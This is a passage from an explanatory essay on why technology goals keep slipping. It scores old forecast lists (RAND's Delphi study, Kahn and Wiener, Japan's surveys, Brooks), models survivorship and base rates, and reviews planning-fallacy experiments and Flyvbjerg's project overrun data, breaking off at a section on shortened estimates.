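The Canadian company D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit machine in February 2007 and called it the first commercial quantum computer. It was an annealer, which takes a problem written as a set of energies, with the lowest energy for the best answer. The machine starts in a simple low-energy state, its energies are slowly changed to match the problem and, if all goes well, it ends near the lowest one. This suits scheduling and similar problems, but D-Wave's annealers cannot run Shor's algorithm at any useful size and do not correct their errors as a fault-tolerant computer would.

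D-Wave sold its first machine, with 128 qubits, to Lockheed Martin in 2011. In 2013 Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang found that a later model solved one type of problem about 3,600 times as fast as a standard commercial program. The comparison was weak because the program was written for a much wider range of problems. Specialised software soon caught up. In 2014 a team that included the physicist Matthias Troyer used carefully optimised software and found no quantum speedup on random test problems.

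Google reported a much larger advantage in 2015, with the annealer running up to 100 million times as fast as one ordinary method on a single processor core. Its researchers had chosen problems that suited the annealer, and acknowledged that other ordinary methods could solve them in comparable time. In 2025 D-Wave reported a simulation of magnetic materials that it said would take a supercomputer nearly a million years. Other groups reproduced parts of it on ordinary computers, but D-Wave replied that they had not matched the hardest cases.

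General-purpose quantum processors without error correction have a similar history. IBM put a five-qubit processor online in 2016. In 2023 its researchers used 127 qubits to simulate a magnet and presented the result as evidence that noisy machines could already be useful. Within weeks, other physicists had reproduced the result on ordinary computers, in one case a laptop.

Annealers have been useful for studying magnetism, and some companies use them for scheduling, usually together with ordinary computers. Even if those companies are satisfied, they may not have needed a quantum machine. A better candidate for a practical use came in 2025, when researchers from JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and elsewhere used a noisy 56-qubit processor to generate numbers and certify that they were random.

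These machines were weaker versions but hardly substitutes, because they did little to reduce demand for a quantum computer that can break codes or simulate complicated molecules. They also helped engineers work towards the strict goal. For example, Quantinuum sells access to Helios, the processor its researchers used for the error-correction experiments of 2026. But they made "arrival" ambiguous, because a quantum computer has been on the market since 2011 or does not yet exist, depending on the conditions it must meet.

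### Robots on Mars

Robotic explorers are a partial substitute for astronauts. The Curiosity rover found that its landing site had once held a lake with water suitable for microbes, and in 2025 NASA reported that Perseverance had found possible signs of ancient life in a rock. Perseverance cost about $2.7 billion. Linck and colleagues estimated that a crewed flight to Mars orbit would add $45 billion to NASA's spending, which would buy about 16 missions like Perseverance, ignoring inflation.

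Rovers work much more slowly than people. Steve Squyres, who led the science team for two earlier rovers, wrote that a person could do most of a rover's daily work in under a minute. But one of his rovers worked for 14 years, far longer than any planned crew would stay. Rovers have weakened the scientific case for a crewed landing more than the cases based on settlement or national achievement, because they cannot replace astronauts for those purposes.

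### A rule for scoring partial arrival

Arguments about whether a goal has been met are easier to settle if the scorer writes down the goal's conditions before looking at the results. The scorer then marks which conditions each device meets, and reports both the date a weaker version first arrived, with the conditions it met, and the date a single device first met all of them.

For the permanent artificial heart, four conditions seem reasonable:

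- It replaces both ventricles.
- It is fully inside the body, with nothing passing through the skin. An external battery that sends power through the skin is acceptable.
- It lasts for years, meaning that at least half of patients are alive with it after two years.
- It is not a wait for a transplant. Doctors implant it as a lasting treatment.

| Device | Both ventricles | Fully inside | Lasts for years | Not a wait |
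|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvik-7, permanent use from 1982 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AbioCor, first used in 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SynCardia, approved in 2004 | Yes | No | No | No |
| HeartMate 3, approved for life in 2018 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aeson, approved in Europe in 2020 | Yes | No | Not shown | No |
| BiVACOR, first used in 2024 | Yes | No | Not shown | No |

The AbioCor came closest, meeting three of the four conditions. The weaker version therefore arrived in 2001, or in 2006 if arrival requires approval. The full version has no arrival date because no single device has met all four conditions. Separate devices have met each one, including survival for years, which continuous-flow assist pumps achieved in the 2009 trial.

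The last column depends on what doctors intend, which can differ from what happens. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Mechanical Circulatory Support Report* classes long-term assist pumps in Britain as "bridging devices". Three years after the operation, 62 per cent of patients were still using the pump and only 11 per cent had received a transplant. For most patients the pump had become the treatment rather than a bridge to a transplant, so a scorer should report the official purpose and the outcome separately.

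### When the aim changes for good reasons

Strict scoring could make almost any long programme look like a failure, because sensible people change their aims as they learn. The heart programme was right to abandon plutonium, and IBM was probably right to build better qubits instead of more than 4,000 poor ones. If assist pumps are enough for most patients, replacing both ventricles may also be the wrong aim for those patients.

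Part of the answer is to choose conditions that describe what the user needs, not how engineers first planned to supply it. A patient who needs an artificial heart needs one that works without a tube through the skin, and plutonium was only one way to power it. If the need changes, the scorer can add the revised goal as a separate entry, with the date and the reason. NASA repeatedly lowered the Shuttle's planned flight rate after failing to reach it, and that failure is a poor reason to count the lower rate as success. Some projects do pass strict scoring. LIGO detected gravitational waves and SpaceX reflew an orbital booster without anyone weakening the goal.

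Choosing the conditions still requires judgement, and the four for the heart were chosen in 2026, when the results were already known. But they are close to the original aims. In 1963 the heart institute's advisers asked for a permanently implantable heart to replace a failing one, and the 1964 programme aimed to make it totally implantable. Neither specified how long "permanent" was. Reducing the requirement from two years to one would not change the result, since fewer than half of the patients with a SynCardia or an AbioCor lived that long. If only the longest survivor counted, the SynCardia would meet that condition but still fail two others.

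## Old forecast lists, scored decades later, and what they show about selection

Once somebody reaches a goal, people stop joking that it is always twenty years away. A collection of goals that keep slipping therefore leaves out most of those that slipped and were later reached, which makes success look rarer than it is. A list drawn up before the outcomes were known avoids this bias, provided that a researcher later scores every item.

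### RAND's 82 experts

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began asking experts to predict when future developments would occur. Gordon and Helmer (1964) published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They had approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

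The panels never met. RAND had developed the Delphi method to get a group opinion without a meeting, because the loudest voice may win and people dislike changing their minds in front of colleagues, as Gordon later explained in *The Delphi Method*. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. In the first round, the science panel named inventions the world needed and could have within 50 years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, the experts divided their probability for each item among several periods. The researchers calculated from these answers the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance, and took the median. In the last two rounds, they reported the majority view, asked dissenters for their reasons, passed those reasons on, and let everyone answer again.

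The answers converged on repeated questions, where the range containing the middle half of them typically shrank to five eighths of its original width. But this convergence doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. The date for widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 within months, partly because Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, blamed vague questions and group pressure for much of the apparent consensus, and advised institutions to drop the method until somebody had validated it.

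Six of the forecasts are close to goals that later became famous for delays. Gordon and Helmer gave a year for each of two, fusion and the intelligence test. Their charts place the other four in order of median date among events with known years, so each of the four can be dated only to a range.

| Forecast | Median date | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated translation | 1971 to 1975 | Met; the US Air Force had a rough system by 1970 | Late; fluent translation of general text came in the 2010s |
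| Implanted artificial organs | 1975 to 1983 | Met by pacemakers | Not met; no machine routinely replaces a whole vital organ for good |
| Reusable booster | By 1984 | Met by the Shuttle in 1981 | Late; 2017 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not met | Not met |
| Crewed Mars landing and return | 1984 to 1990 | Not met | Not met |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Late; language models in the 2020s | Undecided |

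A lenient scorer would count three of the six items as achieved on time, and a strict scorer would count none. The IQ item is hard to score. The panel only required a machine to answer printed questions, some with diagrams, and current language models do this very well. But their training data may have included published tests, so a strict scorer would want new questions.

Later reviewers have mostly been lenient. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short review for RAND, counts artificial organs and translators among the predictions that came true. Gordon lists both among 13 successes, against five misses that include fusion and the Mars landing. That would be a hit rate of 72 per cent, but Gordon was assessing his own study, called the check cursory, and covered only some of the forecasts. The success with artificial organs is especially doubtful. Surgeons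 first implanted a pacemaker in 1958, so if pacemakers count, the panel predicted something that already existed. If the item means a permanent artificial heart and every condition has to be met, it is still unmet.

The panels were also too sure of their timing. When they gave an event an even chance within a certain number of years, they were typically 90 per cent confident of it within 1.8 times as long. If an event has the same chance every year, the ratio should be

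ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.3.

The panels gave fusion an even chance of arriving by 1986, 22 years ahead. Their usual ratio between the time to a 90 per cent chance and the time to an even chance would make it 90 per cent likely by about 2004. If the yearly chance were constant, fusion would not be 90 per cent likely until 2037, and there would be about one chance in seven that it was still missing in 2026. The experts treated these goals more like construction projects, which run late by a limited amount, than like searches that may go on for a very long time.

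Olaf Helmer became more confident after the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer had not claimed that the forecasts were reliable, and a quarter of the science panel had thought fusion would not have an even chance of arriving until 2000 or later. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) told a conference in Tokyo that a permanent Moon colony by 2000 was "virtually certain", a crewed Mars landing by then was almost certain, and economically competitive fusion was very probable.

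### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

That same year, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower.

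About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. A score of 3 meant "not yet", so some of the failed forecasts may still come true.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how many of their 100 "very likely" innovations Kahn and Wiener had expected to appear by the given year. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Since the first 100 were supposed to be likelier, each should have had a chance above 83 per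 cent. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They denied that they were predicting the future, but calling an innovation "very likely" by a given year seems to be a prediction.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, against less than about half in every other field. The Bell Labs summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists the other eight fields, which include aerospace, defence, health and transport. Albright thinks the computing and communication forecasts did better because those fields already had long trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, and because cheaper components let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. Discussing the same list, the economist John Kay observed that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much of materials,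 transport and medicines, and too little only of electronics.

The 80 per cent does not apply to everything that runs on a computer. Business computing needed machines to become cheaper and faster, and they did. Good translation and a high score on an IQ test also needed methods that nobody had in 1964, and computers achieved both decades after RAND's dates.

### Japan's surveys

The Japanese government has the largest set of scored forecasts. It has run a Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971, with more than a thousand respondents each time. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels found about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised by 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives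 results for each survey as of about 20 years after it took place.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Either | Share of topics expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 64% | 24% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 84% | 32% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 71% | 27% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 71% | 13% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 68% | 2% |

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28 to 10 per cent, but the questions also got harder, so the drop does not show that forecasters got worse. The first three surveys had many topics that experts expected to be realised soon, and the fifth had almost none. Topics in later surveys were also more often about whether a technology would become widespread, which is hard to judge and tends to be scored as "partly" realised.

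Selection may have crept into the scoring too. According to NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, the first assessment covered only 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. It seems to have included topics with later dates only if they had already come true. If none of the other 114 had been realised, the true rate was

0.64 × 530 / 644 ≈ 53 per cent,

compared with the reported 64.

Computing again did well, with a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. Cost mattered most in fields such as energy, construction and space. For about 30 per cent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels blamed the arrival of another technology, a reason they gave most often for communications topics.

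The expected dates for some topics slipped, as they did for the famous goals. In 1977 experts expected a way to stop cancer spreading through the body by 1993. In 1992 the expected date was 2007 in one field's questionnaire and 2011 in another's, a slippage rate of 0.93 or 1.2 years for each year that passed. But around 20 years after each survey, the panels judged that 20 to 30 per cent of the topics with dates still in the future were already at least partly realised. In life science, 29 of the 46 topics that the 1992 survey had dated after 2010 were at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

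These early successes depend on generous scoring. Yokoo lists 13 that were more than five years ahead of schedule, and the panels rated all of them "partly realised". One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process, which few people would have said existed in 2009.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight. He has scored them every January since and intends to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought them gloomy when he published them.

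Most of Brooks's predictions use "no earlier than" dates. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it is fairly safe in fields where things usually run late. He predicted that people would use cargo already waiting on Mars no earlier than 2032, and he can be right even if nobody ever goes. His "by" predictions are harder to get right. He predicted more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business was still building new vehicles and the other paused its flights in January.

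Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from August 2026, settled seven more predictions before their dates, leaving 19 open. He had said that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large US cities before 2028. While scoring this, he relaxed his definition to include taxis that remote staff can help, which made it easier for the prediction to fail, and he still expected it to hold. With flying cars he kept to the old meaning, a vehicle that both drives and flies, so air taxis will not count against him. Both choices are defensible, but he made them after seeing how the technologies had developed. (He also admits that he did not foresee how often Falcon 9 would fly. The number of launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years.)

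### Why the survivors look hopeless

Suppose that researchers start work on 100 goals, and that each has a 4 per cent chance of success in every year until somebody reaches it. After 60 years the number left is

100 × 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 9.

Those nine have 60 years of failure behind them, and their supporters have probably promised several dates. A historian who wrote only about them would conclude that such goals never arrive, although 91 of the 100 did. The nine are no harder than the others were. Each still has a 4 per cent chance next year and an average wait of

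1 / 0.04 = 25 years,

exactly as on the first day.

That example assumes that all the goals are equally hard, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that half have a yearly chance of 8 per cent and half only 1 per cent, and that nobody can tell at the start which is which. After 60 years the numbers left are

50 × 0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.3 easy goals

50 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 27.4 hard goals.

About 28 goals remain, and nearly 99 per cent of them are the hard kind. The average wait for a goal picked at random was 56 years at the start, and is now about 99 years for one of those remaining. In this case long failure is evidence of difficulty, and a sceptic is right to take it seriously.

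| Years of work | Goals left if all have a 4% chance | Goals left in the mixed group | Average chance next year in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 66 | 67 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 44 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 9 | 28 | 1.1% |

After ten years the two groups look almost the same, so a historian needs several decades of results, such as those from the Japanese surveys, to tell them apart. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics rises as a survey ages, but that about 30 per cent of topics remain unrealised after decades. If all topics had equal chances, that share should keep shrinking. The wide differences between fields also suggest that some goals are much harder than others. The mixed group is therefore probably closer to the truth, though some of the unrealised topics had become obsolete.

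How much we can learn from a long failure still depends on how many hard goals there were to begin with, and formal estimates for AGI also require an assumption about that number. Both examples also keep each goal's yearly chance of success fixed, but that chance can rise as the work advances. Where engineers can measure their progress, as they could with gravitational-wave detectors, the measurements are better evidence than the number of years that have passed.

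### Counting goals that are still open

Averaging only the goals that have a finishing date underestimates how long such goals take, because it leaves out the slowest ones. This is the reverse of the historian's mistake. Suppose that ten goals start together and six succeed, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 years, while the other four are still open after 40 years. The six finished goals took 20 years on average. Counting the open goals as if they had finished at year 40 raises the average to 28 years, which is still too low because they will take longer than that.

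A better method counts every year in which a goal could have succeeded. The six finished goals contribute 120 years and the four open ones 160. Six successes in 280 years give a yearly chance of

6 / 280 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

or an average wait of about 47 years, more than double the first answer. This assumes the same constant chance for all ten. The median needs no such assumption. Half of the goals had succeeded by year 30, and it doesn't matter how long the open ones eventually take.

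Goals on real lists start in different years, so a forecaster has to work in stages. Suppose that 20 of 100 goals succeed in their first decade. Of the 80 that remain, only 40 are old enough to have had a second decade, and 10 of those succeeded in it. The chance that a goal stays open for 20 years is then

80/100 × 30/40 = 60 per cent.

The younger goals count toward the first decade but not the second, because they have no record for it yet. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method and use it in medical trials, where many patients are still alive when the trial ends.

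Abandoned goals need more care because the method assumes that goals leave the count for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as the young ones do. When a sponsor gives up because the work is going badly, counting the goal as merely unfinished treats the remaining goals as more typical than they are and makes the estimated wait too short. It is safer to report abandonment as a separate outcome, along with replacement by another technology, which the Japanese panels already record.

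### The base rate, and who keeps the score

The lists suggest that somewhat less than half of the technologies that experts think likely within a few decades arrive in full and on time. Albright's judges found 45 per cent, and the futurist Andy Hines, who marked the same hundred forecasts alone and tried to be strict, got 49. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of an older set of American predictions had come true or were on the way, and that experts had done little better than anyone else. How far ahead people look matters more than whether they are experts. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate if they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods.

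The scorer's judgement can change the rate more than any of this. Hines thought another 25 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come close, and counting them would raise his figure to 74 per cent. For Japan's 1992 survey, the rate is 10 per cent if only full realisation counts and 68 per cent if partial realisation does too. The widest gap is in the scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Hines, Kurzweil claimed that 78 per cent of his own predictions were exactly right, but Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, gave him 7 per cent. They may have scored different predictions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap. Any base rate taken from these lists should therefore come with its scoring rule, just as a predicted date for AGI should come with a definition of AGI.

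None of these rates applies directly to a deferred goal. They are measured from the first forecast, when the easy goals are still on the list, whereas a deferred goal has already missed at least two dates. If the mixed example is roughly right, a deferred goal's chances are lower. Japanese survey data could provide a rate for such goals. In 2022 the government commissioned a scoring of 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s, including 147 from the 1992 survey that an earlier panel had marked as unrealised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) puts the overall rate at about 70 per cent, again counting partial successes, but does not give a separate rate for those 147.

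## Experiments and project records on honest underestimation

Many forecasters on the old lists had nothing to gain from naming an early date, yet more than half of their forecasts failed to come true in full and on time. Psychologists have studied this kind of honest error in small tasks, and project management researchers have measured delays in much larger projects.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described what they called the planning fallacy: people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their schedules before. They blamed an "internal approach", in which planners think through the steps of the project in front of them and ignore how long similar projects took. A building will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each of these problems is unlikely,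 but there are many of them. If ten things could each delay the work, with a 10 per cent chance apiece, the chance of avoiding all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

They wrote that adding some extra time rarely corrects the error, because people stay too close to their first estimate. They also noted that the fallacy often occurs even where planners face a penalty for underestimating, so wishful thinking can't explain all of it.

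Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their predictions for the case in which everything went as badly as it could averaged 48.6 days, still a week too early, and fewer than half the students met their own worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Students who predicted longer times generally took longer, so the predictions did contain some information.

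A second experiment covered everyday jobs. Students expected to finish academic tasks in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, in 5.0 days but took 9.2. They seem to have believed their predictions. The experimenters warned some of them that they would check the predictions, but this made no difference, and the students were on average 74 per cent sure of their academic dates, though they met only 37 per cent of them.

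When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done. Only 3 per cent were about problems that might come up, and 1 per cent about problems they had faced before.

Buehler and his colleagues then tried to correct the error. They gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others also worked out what date that habit implied and described how they might come to finish then. In another experiment, different students predicted when someone else would finish.

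| Who predicted, and how | Predicted (days) | Taken (days) | Finished by the predicted time | Average error, early or late (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student, with no instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| The student, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| The student, after applying past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |
| Another student | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 |

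Recalling the past did very little by itself. Applying it to the task removed the optimistic bias, but the predictions were no more accurate because they now erred in both directions. Outsiders were too pessimistic. A forecaster can therefore stop being optimistic and still predict the date poorly.

According to the literature review in *Backward planning*, later researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks. A course page from Colby College describes a 2012 experiment in which people thought of more possible setbacks when they pictured themselves doing the task as an observer would see it. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that in existing experiments, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. A sponsor who rewards speed may therefore get more optimistic dates from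 planners who sincerely believe them.

### Flyvbjerg's database

Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has compiled records of more than 16,000 large projects. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that only 8.5 per cent met their original estimates of both cost and time, and that 0.5 per cent also delivered the expected benefits. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that a little under half came in on budget. If both sources describe the same projects, roughly four in five of those that came in on budget were late.

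Averages differ greatly by type of project. The table's figures come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which compares 274 dams from around the world with other types of project.

| Type | Projects | Average schedule overrun | Average cost overrun | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 122% | 93% |
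| Rail | 308 | 48% | 41% | 80% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 96% | 80% |
| Coal, gas and oil power | 124 | 36% | 31% | 76% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 24% | 71% |
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects do best when they are quick and modular. A solar farm repeats one small job thousands of times, while each dam has to be designed for its own valley. Dam builders also haven't become better at predicting, since average overruns have stayed about the same for 60 years.

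The typical dam took 27 per cent longer than planned, and the worst took 402 per cent longer. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that four in five nuclear projects took no more than twice as long as planned, and that extreme overruns were less common in time than in cost.

Computing projects have a longer tail. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected cost records for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average was 1.8 times the estimate. One small job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes Flyvbjerg and Gardner's figures: 18 per cent of IT projects overran by more than half, and those overran by 447 per cent on average. Since

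0.18 × 447 ≈ 80 per cent,

that minority is enough to account for the whole average overrun.

Above twice the estimate, costs followed a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x times the estimate falls roughly as x^(−1.3). About 41 per cent of the projects that reach twice their budget also reach four times, and 41 per cent of those reach eight. Such overruns would be extremely rare under a normal distribution. Schedules in part of the sample also followed a power law. If they had the same exponent, a project that had already taken twice its planned time would have an even chance of finishing by 3.4 times the plan, and one that had taken four times would have an even chance of finishing by 6.8. An honest forecaster would then move the expected finish date back 1.7 years for every year that passed. But the exponent comes from cost data, and even the worst dam finished within about five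 times its planned period.

### Disputes over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked Flyvbjerg's early study of 258 transport projects. They argued that its sample did not represent transport projects in general, and that overruns looked larger because the study measured them from the decision to build instead of from the later signing of contracts. They also called the choice between "error" and "lie" a false dichotomy.

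Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the decision to build is the right starting point for judging whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, but argued that it understated overruns, because well-run projects are more likely to keep good records and share them. In their data, 86 per cent of transport projects went over budget, and they pointed out that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95 per cent. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) disagreed in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the planning-fallacy explanation rests on artefacts of method.

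The argument that the sample understates overruns is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because many sources supplied their data under non-disclosure agreements. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) avoids this problem by using public records of all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016, also measured from the final decision to invest. The median cost overrun was 2.4 per cent, and 42 per cent of the schemes finished on or under budget. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6 per cent less than planned.

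Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figure for roads, 24 per cent, is higher than that 2.4 per cent partly because it is a mean, which a few disasters can raise. This doesn't explain why 72 per cent of their roads went over budget and only 58 per cent of the English ones did. England may be better than average at building roads. Chapman's study suggests that planners can learn to estimate familiar work, though it covers costs, not dates.

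None of these records isolates honest error, since Flyvbjerg attributes some of the overruns to deliberate understatement.

### Starting before the technology is ready

US weapons programmes are closer to research. In 2006 GAO reviewed 52 of them and found that development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 per cent in programmes that began with immature technologies and 4.8 per cent in those that began with mature ones. A year later the figures were 32.3 and 2.6 per cent, and GAO found that only 16 per cent of the systems had started development with fully mature technologies.

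Schedules show a similar difference. In 2020 GAO found that programmes that had released at least 90 per cent of their drawings before a formal design review ran 10.3 per cent over schedule, while the others ran 50.3 per cent over. Programmes that had tested a complete prototype by then ran 13.3 per cent over, compared with 43.2 per cent for those that had not. Immaturity may not be the whole cause, because programmes that start with unproven technology are probably also more ambitious.

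The Pentagon still starts some programmes before their technologies are mature. Air Force Times reports that this was true of 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025. Some of those technologies had not reached proof of concept, which is level 3 on the technology readiness scale. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in use.

### Five problems at ten years each

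Research goals should slip more than building projects, because nobody can look up how long an unsolved problem usually takes. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no record of similar cases to draw on. A research goal may also require solving several such problems, and it isn't reached until the last one is solved.

Suppose that a device needs five independent problems solved, that separate teams work on all of them at once, and that each has the same chance of being solved every year, with an average wait of ten years. With five teams at work, the first solution comes after 10/5 = 2 years on average. Four problems are then left, and the next solution takes another 10/4 years. The average wait for the last one is

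10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1 ≈ 22.8 years.

| Unsolved problems | Average wait for the last solution (years) | Chance of solving them all within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 63% |
| 2 | 15 | 40% |
| 5 | 22.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 29.3 | 1% |

A planner who considers only one problem estimates ten years, and can honestly repeat that estimate every January until somebody solves the last problem. The promised date therefore slips by one year per year (a slippage rate of 1) for an average of 22.8 years, although every estimate was correct for the problem the planner had in mind.

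Solving one problem can also reveal another that nobody had listed. Once artificial hearts pumped well enough to keep patients alive, patients lived long enough to die of strokes and infections. If each solution has an even chance of exposing one new problem of the same difficulty, each of the original five problems becomes a chain that takes 20 years on average, and the wait for the whole device doubles to nearly 46 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest a related mechanism for IT projects, in which a fault in one component causes faults in the components connected to it. In their simulation, faults that spread this way caused very large overruns.

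### Why a doubling is easier to explain than sixty years

Most of the projects in these records used known methods. The dam study covered only completed projects, and the IT study left out those that their owners had canceled. Leaving out unfinished projects makes delays look shorter, as it does when historians average the delays only for goals that people have reached.

The planning fallacy also produces the wrong pattern of slippage if the bias stays constant. Suppose that the remaining work always takes k times as long as the planners think. Each year that passes removes only 1/k years from their estimate, so the promised date moves by

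s = 1 − 1/k

years. The thesis students took 55.5/33.9 ≈ 1.64 times as long as they expected, which would give a slippage rate of 0.39. A planner who is always wrong by a factor of two has a rate of 0.5. In both cases the horizon shrinks every year and the work gets finished. To produce the rate of 0.98 seen in NASA's Mars dates, the work would have to take about 50 times as long as the planners thought.

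The malaria vaccine was delayed more than these project overruns would predict. In 1984, American officials expected a vaccine within five years. It would have arrived in about 1992 if its schedule had slipped by the same proportion as the average nuclear project's, and in 2009 if it had slipped by as much as the worst dam's. The WHO first recommended a malaria vaccine for children in 2021.

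## Evidence that dates are shortened to win funding

A laboratory may win its budget by promising an early date, whereas a student gains little by predicting that a thesis will be finished early. Strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately understating time or cost to win approval or money, is an obvious possible explanation when a date keeps receding. But early dates can also win money without a lie, because a funder may pick the most optimistic of several honest bids. Some famous early dates also depended on budgets that governments never provided, so calling them failed forecasts ignores the condition the planners attached.

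### Planners who admitted it

Some of the best evidence of lying comes from Martin Wachs, an urban planner at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the 1980s he interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started, according to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its ridership forecast to please a local politician.

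*Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (Lave, 1991) quotes Wachs as saying he knew at least five people who lost their jobs and were blacklisted, either for refusing to revise a forecast or for telling newspapers about distorted ones. But his sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 transport projects, a sample that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui later attacked, to see whether the problem was general. Most of the projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. They argued that honest errors would fall more evenly above and below the true cost and that forecasters would learn from them, yet overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. They concluded that lying was the best explanation but conceded that they had not conclusively proved it.

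The argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because Buehler's students had years of experience with deadlines and still underestimated how long their work would take, though no money was at stake.

### Buying the shortest estimate

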